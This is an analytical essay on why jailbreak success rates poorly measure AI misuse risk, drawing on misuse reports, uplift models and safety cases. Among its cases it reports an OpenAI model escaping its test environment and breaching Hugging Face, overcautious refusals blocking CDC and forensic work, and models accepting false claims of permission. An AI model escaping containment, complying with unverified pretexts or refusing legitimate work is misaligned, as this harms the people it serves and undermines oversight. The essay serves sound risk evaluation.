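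Even a well-measured uplift doesn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial that found models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

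## Linking success rates to actual misuse and to decisions

The most direct way to check whether jailbreak success rates measure danger would be to compare them with actual misuse, which would provide criterion evidence. If the rates did measure danger, models with higher rates would have more misuse per user. Testing this would require many models with different success rates and a count of the harmful acts people carried out with each model's help, adjusted for its number of users. Researchers have plenty of success rates, but almost no usable counts of these acts.

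### Why misuse is hard to count

Severe misuse is too rare to show which of two models is more dangerous before developers replace them, which they do within months. Suppose one model leads to a catastrophe once in 50 years on average, and another once in 100 years. The first is twice as dangerous, but someone watching both would wait about 33 years on average for the first catastrophe, and that one event would hardly settle which model was worse.

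Fraud and hacking are common enough to count, but much of the misuse of models stays hidden. Offenders rarely reveal which tools they used, and someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. Developers can see what happens on their own services but publish only part of it. OpenAI describes one of its disclosures as a selection of cases and "a limited snapshot". According to *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI suspended the accounts of hundreds of people who had asked about such weapons. It reported none of them to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

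The safeguards under test also affect the number of known offenders, so a developer that improves its monitoring can make its own record look worse. Suppose 1,000 offenders use model A, whose developer detects 10% of them, and 500 use model B, whose developer detects 60%. Model A has 100 known offenders and model B has 300, so B looks three times as bad although half as many people misuse it.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of users they scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out people who gave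 up after a refusal or two.

Better counts of misuse would come from sources that don't rely on the developer's monitoring, such as victims, court records and offenders' computers. Researchers could also check whether misuse of a model fell suddenly after its developer blocked a widely shared jailbreak on a known date. If misuse of other models didn't fall at the same time, the jailbreak had probably contributed to the misuse.

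### Did offenders need jailbreaks?

In August 2026, Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs that offenders had accidentally left exposed online. Most of the time, the offender simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The analysis found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. When one model refused, its user switched to an uncensored one, which did the task.

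Models often refused too late to matter. One person with little programming knowledge asked a model for software to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model began to object only after it had delivered the basic tool. By then the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. In another case, a model called a bulk email scheme "phishing-adjacent" but withdrew its objections when the operator made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from.

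A false claim of permission is a jailbreak in the broad sense, but it differs greatly from the ciphers and automated searches that many benchmarks test. It also differs from the plain requests in a baseline test, which usually state a harmful purpose openly, so neither kind of test represents these offenders. A model could score well on both and still accept any user's claim to own the server.

Talos's evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on a developer noticing the misuse. But it comes from people careless enough to leave their logs exposed, so a careful group with a better jailbreak would be less likely to appear in it.

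Developers' disclosures of misuse include many tasks that a model has little reason to refuse. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, in which a group used ChatGPT to write promotional text and adverts for a fake dating service. Such adverts can look exactly like adverts for a real service, but OpenAI thought that the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of men a month.

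Other offenders got around access controls, a kind of evasion that jailbreak success rates do not measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the users behind a pro-Russian influence campaign hid their location with VPNs to avoid OpenAI's restrictions. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers in the Talos logs seemed to be using compromised company accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an attacker who used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

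It is less clear how much jailbreaks matter for the most harmful requests. Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, which safeguards are supposed to catch, but Guru and colleagues classified what people did with the model rather than how they got it to comply. The Decoder mentions a study finding that terrorist groups use every major chatbot and jailbreak them if necessary. Jailbreaks probably matter more for weapons than for fraud, because developers guard weapons topics more heavily.

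Even in biology, a dangerous task may not trigger a refusal. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an experiment in which Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no biology experience, used Claude Code to retrain an open biology model on data its developers had deliberately left out. The work took a weekend, cost about $760 and triggered no refusals. The retrained model did better on the viruses it had been trained on, but its improvement on other viruses could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues consider the immediate risk low because better public models already exist. But a benchmark of openly harmful questions would miss this kind of help.

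### A simple model of the risk

Without criterion evidence, a tester can at least write down how a success rate would have to combine with other quantities to produce harm:

added risk = N × t × g × u × H

Here N is the number of people with a motive, and t is the chance that each of them tries to use the model. g is the chance that the person gets past the safeguards with the effort they are willing to make. u is the added chance of carrying out the attack, compared with using the best alternative, and H is the average harm from a successful attack.

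The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people have a motive and 1% of them try to use the model each year, which makes 100 attempts. Each successful attack does $10 million of damage. A person has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone and a 6% chance with the model, so u is 5 percentage points. Suppose the developer then halves the model's one-shot success rate, from 10% to 5%.

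| Attacker's situation | Chance of getting past safeguards (g) | Yearly harm added by the model | Total yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try, internet as the alternative | 10% → 5% | $5.0m → $2.5m | $15.0m → $12.5m |
| 50 tries, internet as the alternative | 99.5% → 92.3% | $49.7m → $46.2m | $59.7m → $56.2m |
| One try, open-weight model as the alternative | 10% → 5% | $1.0m → $0.5m | $51.0m → $50.5m |

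Halving the success rate halves the harm that the model adds if attackers get one try, but reduces it by only 7% if they get 50 independent tries, because nearly all of them still succeed eventually. In the last row, attackers can fall back on an unguarded open-weight model that gives them a 5% chance of success. The guarded model then adds little harm, and halving its success rate reduces total harm by only 1%.

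The 50-try result assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. If the developer had completely fixed half of the vulnerable requests, retrying those requests wouldn't work, and the benefit would be much larger. Halving the one-shot success rate also helps more when the model is already hard to break. With a one-shot rate of 0.1%, at least one of 50 tries succeeds about 4.9% of the time, and halving the rate lowers that to 2.5%.

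The factors also affect one another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards within reach matters most. If a developer strengthens one model's safeguards, some of its attackers will move to another model, which lowers t for the first and raises it for the second. The attack success rate and misuse count for the first model would both fall, while the total harm might hardly change.

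Sources also disagree about u, the added chance of success. Cisco Talos concludes that an offender's skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI, because unskilled offenders produced working tools that they couldn't improve. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. These findings may be compatible, because Talos looked at the quality of the finished tools, while Guru and colleagues scored how worrying each person's use of the model was.

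Guru and colleagues chose to add their components instead of multiplying them. Under multiplication, a person who had built working malware but had no known victim would get a risk score of zero. Addition is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but, as they make clear, it doesn't estimate expected harm. An attack that cannot succeed does no damage, yet addition can still give it a score above zero because of the attacker's intentions.

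Multiplying the factors also compounds their uncertainty. If each of the five factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 12 in either direction. Measuring the success rate to within two percentage points would barely narrow that range.

### Effort, bounties and response time

Since g depends on how much effort attackers will make, the effort needed to find a working jailbreak is a closer measure of g than a success rate is. A FAR.AI test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, illustrates the difference. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three attacks succeeded 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time.

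The three attacks have nearly identical success rates, but Struppek and colleagues put the attacker's time at about 15 minutes for the first, 45 for the second and 150 for the third. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. These times come from specialists. A novice working alone might need longer to develop the other two attacks, but copying a published one takes no expertise.

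Expert hours therefore measure the effort needed to discover an attack, which only the first attacker has to make. Everyone else only has to find or buy a copy. FAR.AI's dollar figures have the same limit, since they estimate how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own toolkit, not what a buyer would pay.

Bug bounties can provide evidence of how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, if the developer records how many people tried. Suppose 200 experts each spend 20 hours on a bounty and one of them finds a jailbreak that works across requests. The discovery took 4,000 hours of work in total, not just the winner's 20. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence because, although the jailbreak may be hard to find, the reward may also be too small to attract capable people, or a finder may have sold it elsewhere.

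Risk also depends on how quickly the developer blocks new jailbreaks. If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer blocks each one within two days, the model is exposed about 7% of the time. If blocking takes three weeks, it is exposed 70% of the time. A success rate measured on a single day can't distinguish these cases. DeepSeek could block the published jailbreak on its own service, where Struppek and colleagues ran their test, but it can't fix the copies that people have downloaded.

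### A safety case built on effort

Engineers in fields such as defence use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to misuse. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Once that argument fails, the developer has to argue that the model's safeguards are sufficient.

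*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind of argument for a hypothetical developer. The developer argues that its AI assistant, with safeguards in place, adds less than some agreed amount of expected harm from novice attackers with less than $30,000.

Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered, and a red team is paid to get past the safeguards and obtain the answers. The developer grades each reply from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The grades reflect any ability the model loses to a jailbreak, so the developer doesn't have to assume the size of that loss, an assumption Zhu and colleagues warn against.

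Clymer and colleagues suggest telling the red team when they would have lost an account and adding a time penalty, because actually banning their accounts would interrupt the search. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks.

The next step turns hours into risk. If a novice makes Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

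p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The expected harm is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep going. The developer computes this risk with the safeguarded model and again with no model at all, and the difference is what the model adds. (The printed formula for the case with no model uses the success curve for an unguarded model, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

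Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 requests at five a day, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, and 30% of novices would persist that long, so 3% of attempts succeed. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of novices would persist for 80 days, 0.5% of attempts succeed.

The shape of the curve matters as well as its height. Suppose the red team instead needs ten days to find a jailbreak that then works on every request. The project takes 30 days, and if 25% of novices would persist that long, 2.5% of attempts succeed. The safeguards then achieve very little, even if they blocked every attack in the first week and a one-shot success rate measured that week would have been zero.

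Outsiders may find new jailbreaks after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough.

### How well the premises hold

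Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but argue that developers can err on the side of caution in all of them. Some assumptions are harder to set cautiously than others.

The model assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, many novices lacked a workable plan or practical skill, and they might still have lacked them with extra weeks. The developer could account for this by raising the estimated chance of success, but it would need to know by how much.

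The one-month deadline suits a slow project such as making a pathogen, but not hacking. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Clymer and colleagues treat threats this fast as an open problem.

The estimate for bans depends on how hard it is to get another account. The separate red team can't legally steal accounts, so experts have to judge how much theft would help a banned user. The stolen accounts in the Talos and Anthropic cases suggest that this judgement could matter a great deal.

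The model also assumes that novices make a fixed number of requests a day and wouldn't benefit from more. This may hold for someone asking a chatbot about laboratory work, but not for agents that work through thousands of steps unattended. About 80% of the people in Guru and colleagues' sample used Claude Code, an agent for programming.

The simulation also assumes that a newly published jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, though publicity could well attract more attackers. The argument covers only novices following one route to harm, so state-backed groups, or people who retrain biology models as Lukosiute did, would need separate safety cases.

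Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It is still a better basis for a decision than a success rate, because critics can examine how the estimated risk would change if a particular assumption were wrong. However, the model relies on experts' guesses about how many people will attempt misuse and how long they will persist, and red teaming cannot improve those guesses.

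### How 88% became a bioweapons figure

In July 2026, The Next Web ran the headline "No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found," followed by "Attack success rates hit 88%." A reader would naturally conclude that 88% of attempts to get bioweapon information succeeded, perhaps on the leading chatbots in general.

The 88.30% figure comes from a report that Cisco published in May. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. The figure is for one configuration of one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, the rate was 43.47%. Anthropic's models had rates between 11% and 16%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, 7.89%.

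The rate covers conversations in many categories, including murder, forest exploitation and branded content, so it is not a rate for bioweapon questions either. Most categories had only about five attacks per model. A rate for one of those categories could change only in steps of about 20 percentage points, which is far too imprecise for a headline.

Conley and Chang built their prompt collection partly from attacks with high success rates, and tested the models without the filters a finished product may have. They warn against treating a success rate as "an absolute ground-truth harm rate" or an estimate of how often such incidents happen. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* had attributed the figure correctly in May.

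The July articles were based on a real finding. According to The Next Web, Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns. This shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it occurs, whether the information would work, or whether it would help anyone. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, went further than this evidence allows with a headline about "bioweapon recipes".

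The report is more useful for comparing models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in single messages and 24.68% in conversations. For Nova 2 Lite, the rates were about 34% and 7.89%. A company choosing between the two would therefore pick GPT-5.4 based on single messages but Nova 2 Lite based on conversations. Each model received 2,006 single messages but only about 97 conversations, so the two tests probably also differ in the requests they contain, and the length of the exchange may not explain the whole reversal.

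### Rates in release decisions and rules

Conley and Chang propose that companies use success rates to decide whether to release a model. Under one of their rules, a company could hold a release for review if the rate rises by more than three percentage points for any of the three most successful attack methods or the three most vulnerable types of content (in their data, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice). They chose three points to exceed the largest margin of error for any model's overall single-message rate, which is about two points. But the rates for individual attack methods and content types come from fewer prompts and have wider margins, so chance alone could trigger a review. The limit also has no connection to harm, so a model could fail the check for swearing slightly more often, while another could pass despite helping with weapons much more often, as long as the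 rates for the three attack methods stayed within the limit.

Developers consider more than a jailbreak success rate when they make decisions about the most severe risks. In a risk report covering chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists filters, later review of conversations, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response among its protections. This approach is closer to a safety case, in which a jailbreak's importance depends on who could use it and for how long.

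Regulation leaves the choice of measure open. Conley and Chang note that the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST calls for adversarial testing, and that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to undergo robustness and cybersecurity tests from December 2027. Neither the framework nor the Act specifies whether testers should use single messages or conversations, so two companies could both meet the requirement with success rates that measure different things. FAR.AI suggests that governments make public contracts conditional on its minimum standard, a list of known attacks that a model should withstand. Such a standard is easier to defend than a ranking because a model that fails to withstand a published attack plainly has a weakness, but passing would show only that the developer had dealt with the attacks on the list.

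### What low rates reward

If customers and regulators reward a low success rate, developers will look for the easiest way to lower it. Suppose a benchmark has 90 mild requests and 10 severe ones, and a model under attack answers 30 of the mild requests and 5 of the severe ones, for a success rate of 35%. The developer can reduce the rate to 10% by blocking 25 of those 30 mild requests, even though the model still answers half of the severe ones. Training on the benchmark's own attacks or making the model more reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects would also lower the rate.

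Jailbreak success rates don't measure the harm caused when models refuse legitimate requests. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data, a problem that Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty". Neither account attributes the refusals to the pursuit of low success rates, but a developer judged only on those rates would have no reason to prevent such refusals.

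Commercial pressure can push companies to make their models refuse less often. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, while employees kept finding dangerous answers. Some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow.

How strict a filter should be depends on numbers that a success rate doesn't include. Suppose a service handles a million biology conversations a day, and ten of them seek help with a weapon. A stricter filter would cut the share of those ten that get through from 10% to 5%, but raise the share of legitimate conversations it blocks from 0.5% to 1.5%. It would stop one more dangerous conversation every two days and block about 10,000 more legitimate ones every day. That might be worthwhile if each dangerous conversation could bring someone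 materially closer to a mass-casualty weapon. But if the answers only repeat what a textbook contains, the stricter filter would make the service worse, even though it halves the success rate.
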